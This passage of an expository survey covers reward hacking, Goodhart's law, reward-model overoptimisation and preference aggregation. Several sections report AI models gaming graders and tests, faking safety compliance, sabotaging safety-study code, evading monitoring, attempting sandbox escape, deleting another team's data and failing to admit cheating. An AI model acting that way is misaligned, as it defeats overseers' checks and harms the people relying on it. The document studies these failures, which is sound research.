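|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 2% | 38% | 0.56 | 8% |
| 1 | 77% | 3% | 20% | 0.72 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 8% | under 0.1% | 0.91 | 17% |
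| 0.02 | 17% | 83% | under 0.1% | 0.98 | 85% |

Accuracy rises at first because the largest gain comes from replacing answers that score 0 with correct ones that score 0.9. Once few zero-scoring answers are left, the score can rise further only by replacing correct answers with wrong ones that pass more reliably. The score goes up throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would not notice when accuracy started to fall.

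The result depends heavily on how often the policy gives the passing wrong answer at the start. If that were two answers in a million instead of two in a hundred, the policy in the last row would still be right about 99.95% of the time. A verifier flaw that the policy almost never triggers can be harmless until training optimizes the score harder or starts from a different model.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments that trained models against a deliberately biased grader, which scored answers using a *rubric*, a written list of weighted criteria. When the grader was biased towards certain wording or towards answers that praised themselves, the biased score kept rising after a certain step while the unbiased score fell or levelled off. No reward hacking appeared in two other settings. The paper suggests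 that the rewarded behaviour may have been too rare there for the model to find in the time allowed.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images. When the reward depended only on the format of answers about charts, the reward rose 4.7-fold but accuracy rose only 1.1-fold. In some settings, the researchers also examined the answers whose score had risen during training. Wrongly rewarded answers were more common among these than among all answers, as one would expect if training pushes models toward cases where the proxy and the target disagree.

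A flaw can also pass from one model to the next. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a briefing from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recounts an episode that OpenAI described in April 2026. Models had learned in training to mention creatures, developers fine-tuned new models on their outputs, and several models came to fixate on creatures.

### Goodhart's law and the rewards people write

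Economists call this general pattern *Goodhart's law*, after a 1975 paper by Charles Goodhart on British monetary policy. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) mentions universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and raise their ratings.

Random errors alone produce a mild version of this effect. Suppose each answer's score is its true quality plus an independent random error, and that quality and error both follow normal distributions with mean zero and the same spread. The expected quality of an answer is then half its score. Picking the top scorer from a larger pile still gives a better answer on average, but quality rises only half as much as the score. Harder selection lowers quality only when the error is systematic, as with the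 wrong kind of answer in the table.

In a well-known case from 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an agent on a boat-racing game that awards points for bonuses along the course. The agent went round in circles collecting bonuses instead of following the track. By OpenAI's account, it scored about 20% more on average than human players did. Each bonus earned the correct number of points, so the score contained no errors, but it was only a proxy for racing well. It had been a decent proxy for human players because they generally try to finish.

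Nobody at OpenAI had written that scoring rule to train an agent, but experts who do write rewards for training make related mistakes. Serena Booth and colleagues studied how these experts work in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). The true measure of success is often too sparse to learn from, such as one point for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, so practitioners add intermediate rewards and adjust them until the agent does well. Through computational experiments and observations of experts at work, Booth and colleagues found that people can overfit a reward to the learning algorithm they tuned it with, so that it works badly with a different one. The experts also tended to judge how good each situation was by itself, whereas the agent maximises the total reward over time. For example, a bonus for passing a point is sensible if the agent can collect it only once,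 but if the agent can collect it repeatedly, it has a reason to circle that point.

### How rarely a proxy is safe

Could a careful designer find a proxy that is simpler than the target but never misleading? Skalse and colleagues gave the question a precise form. Write J₁(π) for the total reward that policy π can expect under one reward function and J₂(π) for its total under another. The two functions are *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ with

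J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy and a true reward function are *hackable* if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy and lower the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the functions are *unhackable*, and improving the proxy cannot lower the true reward.

One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less. Rewarding both the attic and the bedroom is safe. A higher score then means that the robot cleans at least one more of those two rooms, and the owner can lose at most the kitchen in exchange, so the total value never falls.

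That guarantee holds only if the robot always or never cleans a given room. It fails if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to its owner. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic half the time at random, scores 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 1.5. Switching from the second robot to the first therefore raises the proxy score but makes the owner worse off.

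Skalse and colleagues proved that this holds in general. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or if one of them gives every policy the same value. The reasoning is easiest to follow for policies that may choose at random at the start and then stick with the choice. Suppose both rewards have the same best and worst policies, and some other policy lies 30% of the way from worst to best on the proxy but 50% of the way on the true reward. A policy that follows the best policy 40% of the time and the worst one otherwise lies 40% of the way on both, so it scores higher than the other policy on the proxy and lower on the true reward. Such reversals are ruled out only if every policy sits at the same point on both scales, in which case the proxy ranks policies exactly as the true reward does.

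The theorem holds for any set of policies with some "volume", meaning that small adjustments in every direction stay inside the set. It therefore still applies if we consider only policies that do nearly as well as possible, or only those that are nearly deterministic.

The prospects for a safe proxy are better when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues stated that a safe proxy with a different ranking always exists if two of the policies behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this claim. With only two policies, one truly better than the other, a second reward can only rank them the same way, reverse them or tie them, and none of these gives a proxy that is new, useful and safe. The corrected theorem excludes this case and also requires that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each situation,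 do not all lie on one line.

The theorem shows that a harmful switch exists, but not that training will find it. The definition also treats both directions alike, so a pair counts as hackable if some policy scores badly on the proxy but very well on the true objective, even if training is very unlikely to produce that policy. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They wrote in 2022 that developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice, though they also cited a study from that year in which hand-made proxies led to it in five of nine settings. They advise restricting the policies a system can adopt or limiting how hard it is optimised.

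### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

Many proxies are accurate about what they measure but omit something people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyzed the consequences in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), under fairly specific assumptions. They assume that several attributes of the world matter, that each has a minimum, and that more of any attribute is better. Because resources are limited, increasing one attribute eventually requires reducing another. They also assume that the proxy increases with every attribute it includes and omits at least one.

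If optimisation of a proxy that omits some attributes converges, it converges to a point where every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the system could still raise the score by lowering that attribute and using the freed resources to increase one the proxy includes, so optimisation would not yet have converged.

Suppose a school divides ten hours a week between arithmetic and reading, and the value of its timetable is √a + √r, where a and r are the hours for each. The square roots express diminishing returns. The school starts with two hours of arithmetic and eight of reading, for a value of about 4.24. Then it begins to judge itself by an arithmetic test. Moving to five hours of each raises the value to 4.47, so using the test seems to help. But the test score keeps rising until all ten hours go to arithmetic, which lowers the value to 3.16,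 well below its starting level.

The lower the omitted attribute can go, the worse the end point can be. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if no gain elsewhere can make up for an unlimited loss of one attribute, then for any level of value, optimising the proxy will end below that level if the attribute's minimum is low enough. A timetable can't have fewer than zero hours of reading, so the loss there is limited.

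The result depends heavily on competition for resources. If arithmetic lessons also taught children to read, the school would not have to give up one for the other. This helps explain why some narrow proxies, such as predicting the next word of a text, work well.

### The curve of overoptimisation

In both the table and the school example, the true value rises and then falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured such curves for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. People's judgements are too expensive to collect at every step, so they used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, as the target. They trained other reward models on its labels to serve as proxies, then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

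They measured distance from the starting policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence. For *best-of-n*, where a model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the gain in gold score followed

R(d) = d(a − bd)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The slope is a − 2bd, so the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and is gone at twice that distance. With the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2. For best-of-n the KL divergence is about ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives the number of answers needed to reach each distance.

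| Distance d | Answers sampled (n) | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 150 | 1.00 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0 |

For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve was d(α − β ln d), which peaks at about 37% of the distance at which the gain returns to zero. Reinforcement learning moved through more KL distance both while the gold score rose and while it fell, so the same distance doesn't represent the same amount of optimization in the two methods. Larger policies did better overall, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was very similar to that of smaller policies, and their gold scores peaked at very similar distances.

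These curves describe how one model diverges from another, and the gold model may share blind spots with the proxies it was used to train. The curves are also smoother than some results from games and simulated robots. Skalse and colleagues cite two studies in which the true reward rose along with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train a policy directly on people's comparisons, with no separate reward model to exploit. This is because the comparisons still imply a proxy. The paper measured how often GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the policy's answers to human-written ones. The logarithmic curve fitted this rate with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence.

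Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, included the amount of preference data as a variable in their scaling law, where earlier formulas had left it inside the constants. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Their law accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in results, and it held across model sizes, noise levels and ways of optimising. A developer can use a law like this to estimate how much further training can go with a given number of comparisons before the gains level off or reverse.

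### A model trained in flawed environments

These curves don't show what else a policy learns when it learns to exploit its reward. In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on Claude, the company's language model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted on 31 August, followed several incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations.

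Anthropic already knew that some of its training environments (each a task together with the program that scores it) were faulty. In February its staff saw signs of reward hacking while training Claude Mythos Preview and discarded three days of training. In April they stopped changing the environments for about a month and reviewed them all. More than 10% of the environments in use allowed reward hacking, contained a broken task or had some other fault, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, a Japanese report on the announcement.

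The team deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which they had seen reward hacking or judged it possible. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its sandbox, attack internal systems and other organisations' infrastructure, and alter its own reward function. It also evaded safety monitoring to complete tasks. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's released models did these things to a comparable degree.

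Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a limit to this behaviour. On alignment tests unrelated to hacking, benchmarks or grading, the model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, did no worse than the ordinary version. It refused to help an apparent user with a terrorist plot, and it refused to escape to the open internet when someone tried to persuade it. But when the researchers told it that they would grade the task, and made a grader clearly visible, they could get it to do what it had otherwise refused to do.

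The training seems to have taught the model to do whatever a grader would reward when a grader was present, while leaving its behaviour elsewhere mostly unchanged. That is narrower than a general turn towards harm, but still worrying in a system that does much of its work on tasks with automatic checks. The 80 environments were among the worst available, so the result doesn't show how much of this behaviour a model would learn if roughly a tenth of its environments were faulty.

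The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an earlier Anthropic experiment in which researchers gave a pretrained model hints about manipulating rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to fake compliance with safety rules and sabotage code for the safety study itself. By contrast, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports reward hacking without severe misbehaviour elsewhere. Such studies differ in their starting models and amount of hinting, so it is hard to say which differences determine how far cheating spreads to other behaviour.

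### How often current models cheat

In tests that compare developers, rates of reward hacking vary widely. On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI systems for security, launched a public tracker that includes a measure of reward hacking. The lowest rates in its announcement were between 0.7% and 9.5%, for five named models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

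UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* relays further figures from TechCrunch's report. Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google DeepMind, had a bypass rate of 62.8%, and Grok 4.7, from SpaceXAI, had one of 50.9%. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was only 0.8%. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places.

The leaders did much worse on CheatBench, a test the Center for AI Safety published a few months earlier. It plants ready-made solutions where a model can find them, without expressly forbidding their use. Every model used them often, at rates from 48.2% for OpenAI's Astra to 81.5% for Grok 4.6, according to Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026). Anthropic's Fable 5.1 cheated in 5% of certain game tasks and 100% of knowledge-work tasks such as writing reports. The two tests used different versions of the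 models and different definitions of cheating, so it would be rash to read a low rate on one of them as a general trait of the model rather than a result for those scenarios.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models 475 times each and caught all of them cheating. Stronger models did not cheat more than weaker ones, and the institute attributes the differences in cheating mainly to how developers had trained and aligned the models (Help Net Security, *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*, 2026).

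### Is reward hacking just a bug?

If training practice makes that much difference, developers may reasonably treat reward hacking as a fault to find and fix like any other. This works when the flaw is known. In the example at the start of this section, adding one check that catches the bad kind of answer would make the verifier a good one, and accuracy would then approach 100% as optimization increased.

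*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated auditor that finds and patches flaws in tests for AI agents. On four benchmarks, it cut the share of hackable tasks from nearly all to under 10%. But an auditor finds only the flaws it can recognise. In its analysis of the security incidents, Anthropic says that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment that severe, and that reward hacking gets harder to reduce as models advance.

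Other fixes limit the damage without removing the flaw. A KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, and in the table above, accuracy is 92% with the penalty and 17% without it. But Gao and colleagues found no measurable improvement in the gold score at a given distance from the starting point, so in their setup the penalty worked much like stopping training early. To set the penalty or the stopping point well, a developer needs some measure of the true reward. Correcting for one known bias may not help much. In the 2024 study of direct methods, a correction for answer length did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

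Developers can also keep repairing the reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that the best policy for a repaired reward scores at least as high on the true reward as a chosen reference policy. This result doesn't contradict the hackability theorem, because it compares only those two policies. The guarantee is modest, but it is useful if the reference policy is already acceptable.

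Another approach is to train a monitor to recognise reward hacking, then penalise or discard the outputs it flags. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) sensibly requires such methods to reduce hacking while still improving performance on the real task. However, a penalty makes the monitor part of the training signal, so any hacks it misses will receive more reward than those it catches.

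Asking models to behave has done little to reduce reward hacking. MIRI quotes June 2025 figures from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. With the original prompt, models reward hacked in 80% of attempts. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%, asking the model not to reward hack lowered it to 70%, and asking it to use methods the designer likely intended raised it to 95%. Those models are old now, but the newer tests still show plenty of cheating.

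Some methods try to limit how reward hacking affects a model's other behaviour without preventing the hacking. In the earlier Anthropic experiment, training prompts that described reward hacking as allowed greatly reduced its spread to deception and sabotage, while strict warnings increased it. Training on human ratings worked only partly, since the model behaved well in conversation but stayed misaligned in programming. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether training models on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour would have the same benefit as the permissive prompts, but this did not protect the models. Even when the permissive prompts work, the model still learns to exploit the reward, so it does no better at the task.

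All of these repairs require someone to recognise that a high-scoring output is bad. For a broken programming task, an engineer can usually do that by reading the code. Asking the model is a poor substitute, because in the AI Security Institute's tests, models that had cheated identified what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. The institute considers successful cheating especially dangerous in fields such as AI safety research, where it is hardest to tell whether the work succeeded.

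## Tasks where people disagree about the correct output or have not settled it

On many tasks, careful people disagree about which outputs are good, or one person changes their mind after seeing more outputs. Measuring more accurately doesn't help, because there is no settled answer to measure.

### Variation between annotators that is not error

*Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) describes experiments in which people read sentences from medical texts and labelled the relation between two marked terms. One sentence linked gadolinium agents, given to patients with severe kidney failure, to signs of nephrogenic systemic fibrosis. Some annotators labelled the relation "cause" and others "side effect". By the official definitions, a cause is always enough to produce the disease, while a side effect is only a possible result. But the sentence doesn't indicate which applies, and neither medical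 experts nor ordinary annotators could tell.

The amount of disagreement was informative. Every annotator chose "treats" for a sentence stating that antibiotics are the first treatment for typhus, but they split between "treats" and "prevents" for one stating that people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were in short supply. Keeping only the most popular label would discard the evidence that the second sentence is vague.

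Project managers usually respond to disagreement by writing longer guidelines. Aroyo and Welty found that this removes disagreement without improving the labels. One project told its annotators to assume that geographic relations are static. Under that rule, a sentence about Monica Lewinsky leaving the nation's capital counts as stating that she is located there. Annotators who follow the rule will agree on a reading that many of them would otherwise reject.

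Even the medical experts agreed with one another on only 30% of the sentences. Where they did agree, the most popular answer among ordinary annotators matched theirs 95% of the time. Experts were also more likely than ordinary annotators to report a relation they knew to be true but that the sentence didn't express.

These experiments strongly support the claim that some questions of interpretation have several acceptable answers. Aroyo and Welty's conclusion that truth is entirely relative outside mathematics goes much further than they justify. Whether gadolinium causes the disease doesn't depend on how annotators read a sentence. Their method also treats some answers as bad, because it marks down annotators who consistently disagree with the crowd and with every other individual.

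Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, uses the term *human label variation* for plausible variation between annotators, as opposed to errors such as slips of attention. Annotators may plausibly disagree about whether a comment is toxic, for example, while the question of whether an image contains a bird usually has one answer. Plank cites a 2019 study of language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, which found plausible variation in at least 20% of its data.

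Developers can either resolve the variation into one label or train on all the labels. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators call a comment toxic and 40 don't. If the developer keeps only the majority label, training pushes the predicted probability of "toxic" towards 1. If the developer keeps every label, the average loss is

−0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.6. The same annotations therefore produce either a confident verdict or an estimate of how opinion divides.

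Discarding the minority labels helped in the earlier example of the distracted clerk, because those labels were mistakes. Discarding them here removes what 40% of the annotators think. Even if all the labels are kept, a website has to leave the comment up or take it down, so someone still has to decide whose standard applies.

Separating errors from real variation is hard, as Plank acknowledges. A 60–40 split looks the same whether the minority made mistakes or meant what they wrote. Asking annotators for their reasons helps, and so can asking the same people again later, since a mistake is less likely to recur than an opinion.

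### Criteria that change during grading

Asking again also poses a problem, because the person's opinion may have changed. The woman choosing a warm white for her kitchen formed a preference only by looking at patches on the wall. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports that people grading a language model's outputs similarly refined their criteria as they graded.

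Nine industry practitioners, recruited through a Twitter post, tried a tool called EvalGen. All had experience building products on language models. EvalGen suggests criteria for good outputs and asks the user to mark a sample of outputs good or bad. For each criterion, it also generates several automatic checks, either as code or as instructions to another model, and keeps the one that best matches the user's grades. The outputs came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, now an old model, which had picked out up to three well-known people or things in each of 100 tweets and described them. Participants had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud as they worked.

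Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had at first marked down any output in which the model extracted something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, both wanted to require only that most of the extracted items be proper nouns. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they also work out those criteria by grading, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*.

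Hashtags caused similar trouble. One participant noticed that the model sometimes wrote "Nike" where the tweet had "#Nike", and had to reconsider whether that was acceptable. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said. Two others had the same written rule against hashtags but meant different things by it. One didn't want "Nike" extracted at all, while the other wanted "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both a check for the hashtag character, but the check matched only one participant's grades.

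Shankar and colleagues infer that nobody can fully determine the criteria before judging outputs. A study of nine people using one tool for less than an hour can't establish that this is impossible. The participants volunteered for a study of this problem, and most of them worked on a task someone else had chosen. A person who has run a product for a year may have more settled criteria.

The study also doesn't establish why the criteria changed. The participants with the proper-noun rule may have realised that it had always been stricter than they wanted, or they may have lowered their standard to fit what the model could do. The difference matters for training because in the second case the target moves towards the outputs, and the score improves even though the outputs don't. A researcher could test for this by giving similar graders outputs from different models and comparing the criteria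 they end up with.

Grades from before and after a change in standards contradict each other, and a developer who trains on both gets a mixture of the two standards. Participants liked being able to go back and change earlier grades. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. The two who had graded a few outputs before choosing any criteria found it very useful to do so, and another participant thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

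### How comparison training settles disagreements

When raters disagree about which of two outputs is better, a reward model trained on their answers still produces a single ranking. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows which ranking results.

They use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is or which instructions they followed. They proved that with hidden context, a reward model trained on comparisons ranks outputs by *Borda count*, a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates and a candidate gets one point from each voter for every rival ranked below it.

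Suppose 60% of raters rank three outputs A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If an output gets two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for third, then for every 100 raters A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and C gets 40. B comes first, although 60% of raters prefer A to both B and C.

The reason lies in the Bradley–Terry formula, which in shorter notation is σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). When training has fitted the comparisons as well as it can, each output's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. For A this means

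σ(r(A) − r(B)) + σ(r(A) − r(C)) = 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2

The corresponding totals are 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 for B and 0.4 + 0 = 0.4 for C. An output with a higher score has more predicted wins, so the output with the most actual wins must get the highest score. If C's score is 0, solving the equations gives about 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B.

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first | Reward model's prediction |
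|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The reward model wrongly predicts that most raters prefer B to A. More data of the same kind would not correct this, because no set of three scores can reproduce all three percentages, and the best overall fit gets the comparison between A and B wrong.

B may still be a reasonable choice. Nobody ranks it last, while 40% of raters rank A last, and many people would prefer a compromise to a majority's favourite. But few developers deliberately choose Borda count over majority rule. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of learning from preferences contains a collective decision rule, whether or not anyone chose it.

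Under Borda count, the ranking of A and B depends on which other outputs the raters happened to see, which is hard to defend here. If the developer had never collected comparisons with C, A would have beaten B by 60 to 40. Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% pretended to rank C above B, the totals would be 120 for A, 100 for C and 80 for B, and their favourite, A, would win.

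The theorem assumes that every pair of outputs is equally likely to be compared, that comparisons are unlimited, and that the reward model can give any output any score. None of these assumptions is quite true in practice. According to the survey, a chatbot's possible outputs form a vast, structured space rather than a short list of candidates, and the model changes while developers are collecting data. Borda count is therefore better read as a tendency of the method than as an exact description of a commercial reward model.

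### What comparisons lose about strength of preference

Comparisons are also a poor record of how much an output matters to each rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on applying to college. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the information out.

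Suppose 20% of users have low incomes and gain 10 points each from the information, while the other 80% lose 1 point each from the small inconvenience. Including it raises the average benefit by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. If low-income users gained only 2 points each, including it would lower the average by 0.4 points. But if people always choose what they prefer, 80% choose to leave the information out in both cases, so the comparisons are the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method using only such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average benefit.

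The ranking is still correct if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every output, because they then cancel out like random label errors. It can be wrong when one group feels strongly about particular outputs, as with the grant.

Real raters are less consistent than this when little is at stake for them, so their choices contain some information about strength of preference. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, studied how much this information helps. They gave each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every output and assumed that the user chooses x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). A larger β means that people more reliably choose what is better for them. The *distortion* of a training method is the best average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, for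 the population of users where this ratio is highest.

With β = 5, a user who gains 0.2 from an output picks it 73% of the time, and a user who gains 1 picks it 99% of the time. The second user has five times as much at stake but moves the data only about twice as far from an even split. Suppose that 30% of users get 1 from output X and nothing from Y, while the other 70% get 0.2 from Y and nothing from X. X has an average utility of 0.30 and Y only 0.14. But Y wins about 51% of the comparisons, so a method that picks the more frequent winner will choose Y and achieve less than half the average utility of X.

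Gölz and colleagues proved that if each user makes only one comparison, the distortion of every method is at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β)

on some population, even with unlimited users. For β = 5 this is about 2.5. The usual method of training a reward model and then optimising a policy against it does worse for large β. Its distortion is at least about β, and it can grow exponentially with β once the method also has to keep the policy close to its starting point, as developers normally require. It can even be unlimited if the choice of one output in a pair depends on the other. Direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model, has the same distortion in this analysis.

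Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for the policy that does best in head-to-head comparisons against its strongest rival. If there were no limit on how far the policy could move from the starting policy, it would always choose A in the example with three outputs. Even when the policy must stay close to the starting policy, the method's distortion stays near the lower limit of β/2, so Gölz and colleagues' results favour it for developers who worry about the worst case.

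These are worst-case figures, and a real population may lose little or nothing. People also dispute average utility as a standard, because it requires putting different people's gains on one scale and lets a large gain for a few outweigh small losses for many. A developer could estimate one person's utilities if that person could answer the same comparison independently many times, but ordinary datasets contain only a few comparisons from each rater.

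Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest the more modest remedy of predicting a range of scores for each output. They tested it on a public collection in which half the comparisons reward helpfulness and half reward harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful response higher on 25% of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. One version of their model ranked the harmful response higher on 13% when it used the low end of the predicted range. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

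A model that predicts a range of scores for each output can detect that an output is contested without identifying who objects to it. Ranking outputs by the bottom of that range gives anyone who strongly dislikes an output something close to a veto. That makes sense for instructions on building a weapon, but it could also suppress information about the Pell Grant.

### Why watching people does not settle what they want

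A developer might learn more from what people do than from their answers to questions. *Inverse reinforcement learning* uses a person's observed behaviour to infer the reward function they seem to be maximising. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) described all the reward functions for which a given behaviour is optimal. There are a great many, and Mario Martin points out in a university lecture on the method that one of them is zero everywhere, because every behaviour then earns the same reward.

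Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward doesn't change what the person should do. More observation can resolve some of the rest. If a man walks home past a bakery, he may like the bakery or the exercise, and seeing whether he still takes that route after the bakery closes can show which.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an ambiguity that further observation doesn't remove. People make mistakes, so behaviour depends both on what a person wants and on how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann represent the wants as a reward function R and the person's way of pursuing them as a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy π:

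p(R) = π

An observer sees only π. For any policy and any reward function whatever, some planner connects the two.

A woman sets her alarm for six every morning and then presses the snooze button until seven. She may want to get up at six but lack the willpower. She may be perfectly rational and enjoy being woken repeatedly. Or she may want to avoid sleeping late but be so bad at getting what she wants that she does the opposite. For each explanation, we can build a planner, a model of how she turns preferences into actions, that predicts every button press, including those she would make in a different house or with a different clock. But a robot built to help her would get her up at six under the first explanation and let her keep snoozing under the second.

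Scientists usually choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help here. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that reproduces the woman's behaviour must contain enough information to generate that behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. Three absurd explanations are barely any longer:

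- She wants nothing, and simply behaves this way whatever her preferences.
- She gets a reward for doing exactly what she does, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She gets a penalty for doing exactly what she does, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A sensible explanation also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes, so it is probably longer. Reversing both her preferences and her planner takes only a few more instructions, so the opposite of the sensible explanation is about as simple as the original.

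The argument is partly informal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the sensible explanation could be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what people want or how they go wrong. The observer cannot derive these assumptions from observation alone.

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano imagines a developer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The developer still has to work out roughly what that person wants, and Christiano considers even this "easy" problem wide open.

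Christiano's main reason is that better prediction leads only to imitation. A system that models an expert perfectly will do what the expert would do, mistakes included. To do better, it needs a way to identify which parts of the expert's behaviour to leave out, and more accurate prediction doesn't provide one. Existing methods typically treat mistakes as random noise around good choices. He thinks this is adequate for driving from one place to another but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

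### Replies to the arguments about inferring preferences

Researchers who try to learn what people want can accept these results and still expect to make progress. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) assume that a system can learn a user's intentions accurately enough without a formal definition, and point out that most people can learn each other's intentions this way.

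The reply is sound but incomplete. Armstrong and Mindermann's result concerns behaviour alone, and a user who says "I wish I'd got up at six" supplies information that the button presses don't. Armstrong and Mindermann also observe that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, which suggests that people share normative assumptions. A system could in principle learn those assumptions from people's explicit judgements. But Leike and colleagues deliberately leave aside whose preferences a system should follow and how to combine them, so their proposal doesn't settle disagreements between raters.

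Other researchers build an assumption about mistakes into the system. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues note that people can recognise a goal even when somebody fails to reach it. Their system assumes that a person plans a little way ahead, acts, and then plans again. If someone heads down a dead end, the system can infer that they didn't think far enough ahead, rather than that they wanted to end up there. This works to the extent that people do plan this way. It would help less with the snooze button, where lack of foresight isn't obviously the problem.

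A commenter on Christiano's post suggests that when a person's preference is undefined or very uncertain, a system should protect their ability to choose for themselves, even if this satisfies their preferences less well. That seems a sensible default when waiting does little harm. But someone still has to define what protecting a person's choices involves, and the woman with the alarm could reasonably claim that waking her and letting her sleep would each protect hers.

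### A chess test that depended on two words

An instruction in words avoids some of these problems because the user at least states the task. But the wording may leave open the point on which somebody later judges the system. Hoang (2026) tested such a case with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a November forum post, *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*.

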